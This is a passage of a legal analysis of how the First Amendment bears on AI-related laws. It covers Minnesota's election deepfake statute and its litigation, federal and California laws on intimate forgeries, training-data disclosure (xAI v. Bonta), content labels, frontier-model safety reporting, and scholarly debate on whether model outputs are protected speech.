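Minnesota's statute is the main surviving test of this view. The legislature passed it in 2023 and amended it in 2024. Under the current text, Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, a prosecutor must prove that:

- the item is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows real speech or conduct, and its production depended substantially on technical means rather than on a human impersonator
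- the defendant disseminated it or made an agreement to disseminate it
- the defendant knew it was a deepfake or recklessly disregarded whether it was
- the person depicted did not consent
- the defendant intended to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election
- the defendant acted within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting had begun for a primary or general election

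The 2023 version covered anyone who "reasonably should know" that an item was a deepfake. That is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than recklessness, and recklessness is closer to what a public figure must prove in a defamation case. AGORA's *Minnesota House Bill 4772*, which gives the old and new wording, shows that the amendment also added the period before conventions but deleted a clause covering the 90 days before any election. Coverage before an election now starts when absentee voting does, which in Minnesota is normally 46 days before the election, so the amendment roughly halved the period before a November vote. Both federal courts that described the change, however, called it an expansion.

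A first offense normally carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. A second offense within five years carries up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A candidate for state or local office who is found guilty also forfeits the nomination or office.

The statute is easier to defend than AB 2839 in several ways. It covers flattering fakes as well as damaging ones if the person who spread them meant to influence the election result. Only prosecutors, the attorney general, the person depicted and a candidate likely to be injured can ask a court for an order against a deepfake, and the statute does not let every offended viewer sue for damages. The consent element also ties the offense to the theft of someone's identity.

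The intent element narrows the law less than it seems to, because almost everyone who shares a political video before an election hopes to influence the result. The state also does not have to prove that anyone believed the fake or that it was likely to cause harm. A court may issue an order against a person "reasonably believed to be about to violate" the law. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance*, the Eighth Circuit objected to very similar wording.

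The exemption for human impersonators has drawn particular criticism. In a brief for the law's challengers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) recalled that when a legislator worried about *Saturday Night Live*, a senator replied that its fans "can rest easy." The show was safe because its actors do their impressions in person. The exemption makes sense for a televised sketch, since viewers know they are watching an actor, but much less sense for an audio clip, where a gifted mimic can deceive listeners as thoroughly as software can.

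### Why the Minnesota law still stands

Two lawsuits have failed to stop the law so far, and in neither did a court decide whether it is constitutional.

Christopher Kohls and state representative Mary Franson sued in September 2024. To have standing, each had to show that the law threatened something they wanted to say. Judge Provinzino held that Kohls lacked standing because no reasonable person would take a labeled parody such as his mock Harris ad for a real recording, so it was not a deepfake under the statute. Franson had shared Elon Musk's unlabeled repost of the same video. She had standing, partly because Governor Gavin Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar had treated Musk's post as realistic.

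Franson lost anyway because she had waited more than 16 months to ask for a preliminary injunction, after voting for the law in 2023. The Eighth Circuit affirmed on February 9, 2026. She argued that her delay should be counted from the 2024 amendment, but Chief Judge Steven Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, wrote that the amendment had changed only the timing and the penalties. He overlooked the new state-of-mind standard, which Provinzino had listed, but this probably made no difference, since a change that narrowed the law gave Franson no new reason to sue. The plaintiffs' lawyer said they wanted guidance on the constitutional question, but Colloton wrote that the court "does not sit to dispense guidance" on matters it need not decide.

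Minnesota had also submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, to show that counterspeech could not defeat deepfakes. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the declaration cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented. Provinzino excluded the whole declaration. If a court applies strict scrutiny, Minnesota will need better evidence that counterspeech is not enough.

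X Corp., the owner of the social network X, filed its own suit in 2025. Provinzino put its constitutional claims on hold while the Kohls appeal was pending, as Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* reported. She let X go ahead with a claim under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for what users post, but dismissed it for lack of standing on December 2, 2025. X had said that it left users to correct misleading posts through Community Notes. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, by law professor Eric Goldman (2025), quotes her reasoning for the dismissal, which was that a company "agnostic" about why its users post deepfakes has no intent to injure a candidate.

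The ruling did not address X's First Amendment claim, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* noted. X has since amended its complaint. Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the attorney general wants the judge to dismiss that version too. Kohls and Franson's case is on hold for possible coordination with X's.

Minnesota will probably struggle to defend its deepfake law when a judge reaches the merits. The law is broader than the statute in *Minnesota Voters Alliance* because recklessness is enough to violate it and it covers any subject. A newer ruling from Montana supports this prediction. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* describes a political committee that added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers. Three candidates filed complaints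 under Montana's 2025 deepfake law. On September 16, 2026, a federal judge found that protecting elections was a compelling interest, but that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and was not narrowly tailored. The preliminary injunction protects only the committee and its treasurer.

### Older and narrower laws

Even critics of Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes accept that the state can punish some deepfakes. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor interviewed in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), said that a candidate could sue over a defamatory deepfake and that a rule limited to specific fraud would be easier to defend. The libertarian magazine Reason also acknowledged that a deepfake might be part of a fraud or campaign finance case.

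Defamation law works especially well against the person who makes a deepfake. Public figures must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, a standard called actual malice, and someone who fabricates a confession knows it is false. Actual malice is much harder to prove against the thousands of people who repost the clip, since most of them may believe it is real.

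Likeness rights treat a person's face and voice much like property. Many states recognize a right of publicity, which typically covers advertising and other commercial uses. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a human cannonball to sue a television station for broadcasting his entire act, largely because he could lose money if people watched at home for free. A singer whose voice is cloned can make a similar claim, but a senator's loss from a fake speech is mostly political.

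The NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give people a federal right over realistic digital replicas of their voice or likeness. The right would extend beyond advertising, and platforms would have to remove unauthorized replicas after notice. The bill exempts news, commentary, satire and parody. These exemptions make it easier to defend constitutionally, but they also give anyone who posts a political fake a reason to call it commentary.

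Laws against impersonating officials are older and have a better record in court. A federal statute punishes anyone who pretends to be a US officer or employee and acts as one. The Ninth Circuit upheld it after *Alvarez* in *United States v. Tomsha-Miguel* (2014), a case against a tax preparer who had faked a letter from a congressional office. This is about the closest existing law comes to the forgery argument. But most political deepfakes depict candidates, and candidates who hold no office have no official authority to counterfeit.

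### The Biden robocall

These laws work unevenly, as the robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before New Hampshire's January 2024 primary shows. The call reached thousands of voters, urged them not to vote and appeared to come from a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

New Hampshire charged Steve Kramer, the political consultant who had commissioned the call, with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate. Kramer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. His lawyers added that the recording never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that primary. In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict didn't resolve any First Amendment question, but the case shows how much defendants can dispute the elements of even a tailored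 criminal law.

Federal regulators had more success. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million in 2024 under a law against falsifying caller ID with harmful intent. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The League of Women Voters and several recipients of the calls also sued, and a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $22,500 to three voters.

The FCC fined Kramer for the false phone number rather than the false voice. The same law would have applied if he had hired a human impressionist, which makes it much less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. But because the law depends on a false phone number, it can't be used against a video on social media.

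### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress has gone furthest on sexual images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers "digital forgeries," meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic images. For a forgery depicting an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image was not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor.

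These elements resemble the limits Breyer wanted in *Alvarez*, and courts have accepted comparable laws on real images. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's ban on sharing private sexual images even under strict scrutiny. A fake can be as humiliating as a real image, though the privacy interest is not quite the same because a fake reveals no true secret. A commentator on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought a law on AI-generated intimate images much easier to defend than one on political speech. Even so, a federal appeals court in October temporarily blocked Minnesota's separate ban on "nudified" photos, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

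The federal act's removal duty is more controversial than its criminal section. Since May 2026, covered platforms must delete a reported image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the duty. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the duty lacks the criminal section's exception for matters of public concern. Copyright law lets a user contest a removal and penalizes people who knowingly send false notices, but this act does neither. Platforms are not liable for deleting in good faith and risk a federal investigation if they hesitate, so it is safer for them to delete an image before examining the request closely.

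The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of this abuse and had sought criminal penalties for years, opposed the removal provision for similar reasons. Its objection is more credible because the group has good reason to want such images removed. Trump gave critics another argument when he told Congress that he would use the law for himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online. The act covers only intimate images, but a politician could still send a platform a bad-faith notice about other content and hope that nobody checked it.

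### Two fake clips

Suppose a campaign volunteer in Minnesota posts a realistic, unlabeled deepfake of the opposing candidate confessing to taking kickbacks, four days before a November election. On election day, someone else posts one of a county election director announcing that the polls have closed early because of a power failure. Each made the clip alone, knew it was false and asked nobody for money.

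| Law | Candidate's fake confession | Official's fake announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's election deepfake law | Every element is met | Fails if the maker wanted chaos and did not care who won |
| Defamation | Met for the maker; actual malice fails for people who believed the clip and shared it | Probably fails on damage to reputation |
| Fraud | Fails: nobody gave up money or property | Fails for the same reason |
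| Right of publicity | Usually fails: no commercial use | Usually fails: no commercial use |
| NO FAKES bill | Probably met, unless the clip counts as commentary | Probably met, but the claim would belong to the director and not to voters |
| Federal law on impersonating officers | Fails: a candidate is not a federal officer | Fails: a county official is not a federal officer |
| Minnesota's law on false voting information | Fails: the clip does not concern voting rules | Met if the maker meant to keep people from voting |
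| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Fails: not an intimate image | Fails: not an intimate image |

The candidate has a strong defamation case, which *Masson* practically describes, but no court will decide it in four days. The candidate could seek an immediate order under the deepfake law, but the volunteer would argue that the order is a prior restraint and that the law is probably unconstitutional.

The fake announcement has less political content and could do more direct damage, yet older laws barely cover it. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance*, the Eighth Circuit criticized the statute that fits best. Prosecutors may still use that statute because the ruling exempted only the Alliance and its members, but any defendant would cite the decision.

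Federal prosecutors charged Douglass Mackey under another statute, which forbids conspiracies against people's rights, for posting images in 2016 that falsely told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him, but the federal appeals court in New York reversed the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. The person who faked the election director also worked alone.

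A legislature could close this gap by adapting the federal impersonation statute to election officials. The law would make it a crime to pose as an official to give false voting instructions. It would draw on Kennedy's reasoning about the integrity of government and would not restrict candidates, satire or campaign argument. The drafters would still have to explain why a voter deceived by a fake official deserves more protection than one deceived by an anonymous post giving the same false poll closing time.

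## The view that disclosure should replace bans

Judges who strike down deepfake bans usually point to less restrictive ways of protecting the public, and disclosure is one of the least restrictive. Supporters of disclosure laws would put duties on the companies that build AI systems rather than on speakers. Those companies would have to label the images and audio their systems produce, describe their training data, or publish what they know about the dangers.

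Some of the support for disclosure comes from people who usually fight speech laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University often sues governments over censorship, but it sided with California when xAI challenged AB 2013, the state's training-data law. Its lawyers argued that large developers control what outsiders can learn about AI systems, and that disclosure helps people make decisions as citizens as well as consumers (Knight First Amendment Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Stephany Kim, one of those lawyers, said the companies should not also be "the ones deciding what the public gets to know" (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*).

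Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared a training-data summary to the ingredient list on a food package. Parents might want to know whether a chatbot's training data came from collections known to contain child sexual abuse images. A bank buying an AI model might want to know whether the data exposes it to lawsuits.

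The group took its theory from the law professor Robert Post. The First Amendment protects a speaker's freedom to decide what to say in politics, but Post argues that in commerce it mainly protects the flow of accurate information to customers. On his view, a law that makes a company reveal a fact about its product serves the amendment's purpose. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House that takes this approach, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for the data behind high-impact models.

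Opponents reply that a law requiring true statements still compels speech. The Supreme Court recognized a right to stay silent in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), when it let a New Hampshire couple cover the state motto on their license plates. Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the business-oriented Washington Legal Foundation, calls disclosure "the feckless legislator's favorite tool" in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*. He argues that it lets legislators claim to have acted while companies bear the burdens, including lost trade secrets and the risk of penalties for an incomplete answer. He also asks what would limit the power to compel disclosure, since consumers might find almost any fact about a company interesting.

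### *Zauderer*, *NIFLA* and the word "uncontroversial"

In 1985 the Supreme Court reasoned that requiring an advertiser to disclose a fact interferes with speech much less than a ban would, and that the advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in withholding such a fact. The case involved Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised in newspapers for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients would owe no legal fees if they recovered nothing, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and the Court upheld that part of his punishment while overturning other parts.

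*Zauderer* was an easy case because the advertisement was misleading without the missing fact, and nobody disputed that the fact was true. Courts have since had to decide whether its lenient test applies when either condition is absent.

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply to a factually accurate notice about abortion. California required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions, with a phone number to call. The Court reasoned that the notice advertised the state's services rather than the centers' own, and that abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." California also required unlicensed centers to disclose that they had no medical license. That requirement failed even under *Zauderer*, because the state had shown only a hypothetical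 harm and the required wording could drown out a center's own message.

The majority added that it did not question familiar health and safety warnings or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. States defending AI disclosure laws rely heavily on that passage. But the Court did not explain whether "uncontroversial" means that nobody disputes the fact or that the subject does not divide people.

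Judges in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and eight other western states, have used the word in both senses. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), they upheld a rule requiring cell phone shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to radiation above federal guidelines. People disagreed about the danger, but the rule did not make shops take sides in a political dispute. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, later panels rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. The second approach is more worrying for AI laws, since experts disagree about many of AI's dangers.

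### The Ninth Circuit's 2024 rulings

In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two California disclosure laws. It applied strict scrutiny because it thought the required reports were not commercial speech.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a children's online safety law. Before offering a new service that children were likely to use, a company had to write a report on the risks to them and a plan to reduce those risks. The judges objected that this made companies "opine on" whether children might see harmful content, and so judge other people's speech. The reports were confidential, but the judges held that the First Amendment still applied.

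In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the owner of the social network X challenged a law that required large platforms to report to the state on how they defined and moderated hate speech, racism, extremism, misinformation and similar content. The trial judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the appeals judges disagreed because a company would have to translate its practices into categories chosen by the state and so reveal its opinions on divisive subjects. They added that a platform's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech.

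Together, the rulings suggest that a state can more easily require a company to publish its existing rules than to assess itself. The distinction is workable but unstable, because even a plain description involves some judgment. For instance, a developer has to decide what counts as one dataset before it can say how many it used.

### Whether *Zauderer* covers more than misleading advertising

Companies that challenge disclosure laws often argue that *Zauderer* applies only to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, since the Supreme Court has upheld no other kind under that test. If the companies are right, most AI disclosure laws would face at least intermediate scrutiny, because they apply whether or not the developer has misled anyone.

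Most appeals courts that have considered the argument have rejected it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld country-of-origin labels on meat under *Zauderer* in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit said in *CTIA* that a state may pursue goals other than preventing deception. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology also points to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court cited *Zauderer* when it told lower courts to check whether disclosure requirements for social media platforms unduly burdened expression. Those requirements did not concern misleading advertisements. But the justices sent the case back without applying the test, so *Moody* provides only modest support.

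In *Chiles v. Salazar*, its 2026 ruling on talk therapy, the U.S. Supreme Court treated compelled disclosure of "factual, noncontroversial information" in commercial speech as a recognized exception to its usual rules. That makes it harder to argue that the exception no longer exists, but the case did not involve commercial disclosures, and the Court did not define how far the exception extends.

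Oregon requires drug companies to explain certain price increases, including the financial and nonfinancial factors behind them, and it publishes many of the explanations. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were commercial speech and that the requirement survived intermediate scrutiny, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. The industry's trade association asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. It wants the justices to decide whether a state can satisfy intermediate scrutiny merely by correcting "information asymmetries" about a product, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026). xAI filed a brief supporting the association.

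On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the solicitor general, who represents the federal government before the Court, for an opinion on the petition. Morgan cites an estimate that the Court takes 70 to 75 percent of the cases in which it makes such a request. The administration may well be sympathetic to the companies, since in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

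### *xAI v. Bonta* under each test

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California. It has no exception for small companies or free products, and it covers systems released since January 2022, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, explains. It exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal agencies. Everyone else must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers 12 topics, which amount to:

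- the sources or owners of the data, and whether the developer bought or licensed it
- the types of data and the number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate
- whether the data includes personal information, aggregate consumer information, or material protected by copyright, trademark or patent
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
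- whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated
- how the datasets further the system's intended purpose

The law has no penalties of its own, but a legislative analysis expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. Judge Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in the Central District of California, denied a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. His opinion, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, shows how much depends on the choice of test.

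xAI argues that AB 2013 should face strict scrutiny. It says the summaries the law requires are not commercial speech because they do not propose a transaction and the company has no economic reason to publish them. It also compares AB 2013 to the law in *X Corp.* and says California's real aim is to change what AI models output by exposing biased training data.

Bernal disagreed. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models. The passage about bias that xAI quoted came from a labor federation's argument for the bill, and the statute doesn't require developers to discuss bias. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, also finds this part of xAI's case weak and doubts that exemptions for security and defense amount to content or viewpoint discrimination.

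xAI's argument about economic motive would prove too much, because no tobacco company wants to print health warnings. Its lawyer also weakened the comparison with *X Corp.* at the February hearing by likening training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets. If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny anyway, AB 2013 would probably fall, because the state has less restrictive options, such as voluntary standards or its own testing of AI systems.

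Bernal chose the intermediate *Central Hudson* test. He noted that the Supreme Court had made little use of *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and he thought AB 2013 was even further from that setting than earlier cases. He relied on *Milavetz v. United States* (2010), in which the Court mentioned an earlier case that applied *Central Hudson* to advertising that was not inherently misleading. But that case concerned limits on what lawyers could say in advertisements, not facts they had to disclose. His choice is also hard to reconcile with *CTIA*, which binds trial judges in California, although the Ninth Circuit's use of intermediate scrutiny for Oregon's drug-price law gives him some support.

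Applying the test, Bernal said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. He also faulted xAI for its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

Yet Bernal saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. That was not enough for a preliminary injunction, and xAI had little evidence. At trial, the state will have to justify the law. xAI could try to prove that high-level summaries do little to help consumers, or that California could make AI systems transparent enough while requiring less disclosure. Bernal added that consumer curiosity is generally not enough to justify a disclosure requirement, an idea that goes back to a 1996 ruling against Vermont's labels for milk from hormone-treated cows.

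OpenAI's first summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and xAI's is similarly general. Companies will struggle to show that publishing a few paragraphs like these burdens them much, but California may also find it hard to prove that anyone can use them to compare two models.

AB 2013 would probably survive the *Zauderer* test. Bernal wrote that he might be inclined to find the disclosures factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Most of the 12 topics cover dates, sources and quantities. xAI's strongest objections are to the two topics about purpose, since explaining why a developer cleaned its data could reveal a view about which content is harmful. The copyright topic might also be vulnerable because, although whether the data includes copyrighted material is a factual question, the answer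 could help someone sue.

xAI makes two other constitutional arguments. It says the law is too vague, because the statute does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal was unconvinced, partly because xAI used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint. The company also argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, since even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that xAI has not identified a single secret it would have to publish.

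The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not ruled by November 28. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, which is essentially Morgan's question. xAI must still comply, and the proceedings before Bernal are on hold.

The judges could rule for California solely because xAI offered too little evidence, without choosing between *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that supporters of AB 2013 consider a broad ruling for xAI unlikely but fear that it would endanger AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and possibly disclosure laws for other industries.

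### Labels and safety reports

The same cases give a rough ranking of the duties that states have placed on AI companies. The table starts with the duties that look safest.

| Duty | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden labels and detection tools | Product labels upheld under *Zauderer* | The labels are attached to users' own speech |
| Facts about training data | Product labels; the Oregon drug-price ruling | The summaries may be too general to help anyone |
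| Ban on false statements about following a published safety plan | *Central Hudson*, which leaves misleading commercial speech unprotected | Some of these statements may not be commercial |
| Publication of a safety plan | *X Corp.*, on existing company policies | The state decides which topics the plan covers |
| Published assessments of catastrophic risk | *NetChoice v. Bonta* | The company must make contested predictions |
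| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | *United States v. Alvarez* | It can apply to public debate |

#### California's AI Transparency Act

SB 942, which California enacted in 2024, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It applies to images, video and audio, but not text. The company behind each system must put a hidden label in everything it creates, giving the company's name, the system and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The company must also let users add a visible label and provide a free tool for anyone to check whether its system made or altered a file. AB 853, passed in 2025, moved the law's starting date to August 2, 2026. From January 2027, it also requires large platforms to show users the origin data they find in a file and bars them from knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must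 let users add a hidden label to genuine recordings.

The hidden label is close to an ideal *Zauderer* disclosure. It contains a few undisputed facts about how a company's product made a file, and the company expresses no opinion about whether the file is deceptive. It also leaves the picture and sound essentially unchanged, so it can't drown out the user's message as the notices in *NIFLA* might have. The detection tool is even safer in one respect, because it gives results only to people who ask for them.

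A challenger would point out that the label is attached to the user's speech, not the company's. A campaign video that an activist makes with an AI system is political speech, and the Supreme Court has applied strict scrutiny when a state required disclosures within fully protected speech. The activist might also want to stay anonymous, a right the Court protected for campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). SB 942 reduces that problem by forbidding the detection tool to reveal personal data embedded in a file. A cautious user might still worry about a unique identifier if the company kept records linking it to an account.

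SB 942 avoids a harder constitutional challenge by making the visible label optional, so nobody has to put a warning on a joke. But a person who wants to deceive voters will leave the label off, and most viewers will never run a file through a detection tool. The law is therefore most useful to journalists, platforms and fact-checkers, who can check for the hidden label and tell the public what they find. It does nothing about AI systems whose makers ignore it.

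#### Safety plans and risk assessments

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety plan, follow it, and release a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar requirements.

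An incident report is the easiest of these duties to defend, because it describes an event that has already happened. A published safety plan resembles the existing policies that the *X Corp.* judges thought might be commercial speech. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 makes a company write a plan on topics the legislature chose, though the company can set its own danger thresholds and use its own words.

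The risk assessments are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court rejected a requirement in California's children's law that companies identify risks and explain how to reduce them, and SB 53 requires frontier developers to do much the same. A developer's estimate of whether a model could help someone build a weapon is also a prediction about which experts disagree. California can reply that the children's law made companies judge whether content was harmful, whereas SB 53 mostly concerns deaths and physical damage. It can also argue that customers care whether a product is dangerous, but that argument is weaker for models a developer uses only internally, because those models have no customers.

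Litigation over California's climate laws gives an early indication of how judges may see the difference. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. Environmental Law Reporter's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce v. Randolph* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during an appeal but left SB 253 in force. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* describes how the judges at the January 2026 hearing tested the line between standardized data and a narrative that depends on judgment. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was concerned that the risk reports would require information some companies consider controversial, Bloomberg Law's *California Climate Reporting Rules Encounter Court Skepticism* (2026) reported. The order is only temporary, but AI risk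 assessments are more like the reports required by the blocked law, while facts about training data are closer to emissions figures.

#### False statements about risk

SB 53 and the RAISE Act also forbid certain false statements, so they restrict speech as well as compel it. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such statements about whether it is following its safety plan. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

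The rule about safety plans is the stronger of the two. If a company tells customers that it tested a model when it did not, it is making a checkable false statement about its own product, which *Central Hudson* does not protect. Such a statement can count as commercial speech even outside an advertisement. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court treated Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without ruling on the issue, so other courts may take a different view.

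The rule about catastrophic risk covers more than product claims. A chief executive who tells Congress that fears of AI disaster are exaggerated is taking part in a political debate, even if the company would profit from being believed. Under *Alvarez*, the state could not punish that opinion merely because officials thought it was misleading. The good-faith exception would help only after the executive had begun to worry about an investigation. A court could keep the rule constitutional by limiting it to factual claims about a company's own models and tests, or legislators could write that limit into the statute.

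## The view that model outputs are not protected speech

Disclosure laws regulate what a company publishes about its model but not the text the model generates. A more radical defense of regulation covers that text too. On this view, the text is the output of a product, so a state can require it to be safe without satisfying strict scrutiny.

In the election deepfake cases, someone had posted or planned to post each video or image, so the cases didn't test whether model outputs are protected speech on their own. Christopher Kohls, for example, made the AI-voiced Harris ad his own message when he published it. When a chatbot answers a private question, nobody has yet adopted the answer as their own, and scholars disagree about whether it is speech at that point and, if so, whose.

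### A message that nobody sends

*AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) makes the fullest case for this view. Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, worries mainly that free-speech doctrine will block laws against catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical weapons. He begins with video games, which the U.S. Supreme Court protected in 2011 because they communicate their makers' ideas, as books and films do. For example, the designer of *Papers, Please*, a game about a border officer in a totalitarian state, built its scenes to express ideas about such states.

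Developers want a large language model to be able to discuss anything, so most of its answers concern subjects the developers have never thought about, and many contradict their opinions. For example, GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, but Salib doubts that anyone at OpenAI was trying to say anything about rootworms.

Even developers who had a message would struggle to convey it through a model's outputs. A model learns its own rules from hundreds of billions of words, and nobody can reliably predict its reply to a new prompt. Developers can shape its general behavior afterward by having people rate its answers and training it to give more answers like the ones rated highly. Salib compares this to a mother teaching her child to be kind. If the child then says "I love Aunt Jennifer," the mother has not said that she loves Aunt Jennifer, and she may not even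 like her.

Salib also rejects the other possible speakers. He once asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, and the poem mentioned cream, which isn't in the traditional recipe. If the poem were the user's speech, the mistake would be his. The model has no speech rights of its own, he argues, since even foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights and a federal appeals court once denied them to a talking cat. The company that owns the model can't claim the outputs as its speech either, because corporate speech rights derive from the people in the corporation, and none of them is speaking.

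Other scholars reach the same result more directly. In the Washburn Law Journal (2024), Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik argue that the First Amendment is irrelevant because outputs merely resemble the training data statistically and contain no ideas or views. Salib thinks they claim too much, because models can solve problems that were not in their training data. Two Stanford law graduates propose a test of "speech certainty," under which words are speech only if the speaker knew what he was saying when he said it. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights*, that would exclude the output of every system trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model to reduce its errors. The test seems too broad, since it could also exclude the output of software that translates a speech or ranks a news feed.

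The classification matters because speech law often depends on what a person knew or intended. A public figure suing for defamation must prove actual malice, and a state that punishes incitement must prove that the speaker meant to cause imminent lawless action. Those tests make little sense for a sentence that no human planned. Strict scrutiny also requires a narrow law, but Salib argues that the law needs a margin of safety because control over models is imprecise. To stop a model from explaining how to make nerve gas, a law might have to penalize help with tear gas as well. Ordinary product law avoids both difficulties. A court can hold a company liable for faulty brakes, for example, without asking what anyone intended.

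### Protection through the company

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), the best-known defenders of the opposite view, agree in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that a model has no rights and "no self to express." But they argue that restricting a model's output can violate the rights of the company that built the model, the people who read the output or the people who use the model to write.

Volokh and his co-authors compare an AI company, which chooses training data and refines the model with human feedback, to a newspaper publisher, which hires reporters and sets policies. In 2022, for example, Anthropic researchers gave a model a written "constitution" to guide its answers. They admit that this argument may prove too much, because almost any business decision affects a company's speech. They also concede that models produce things their makers never contemplated, and they leave the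 company's claim unresolved because they think users' rights are enough.

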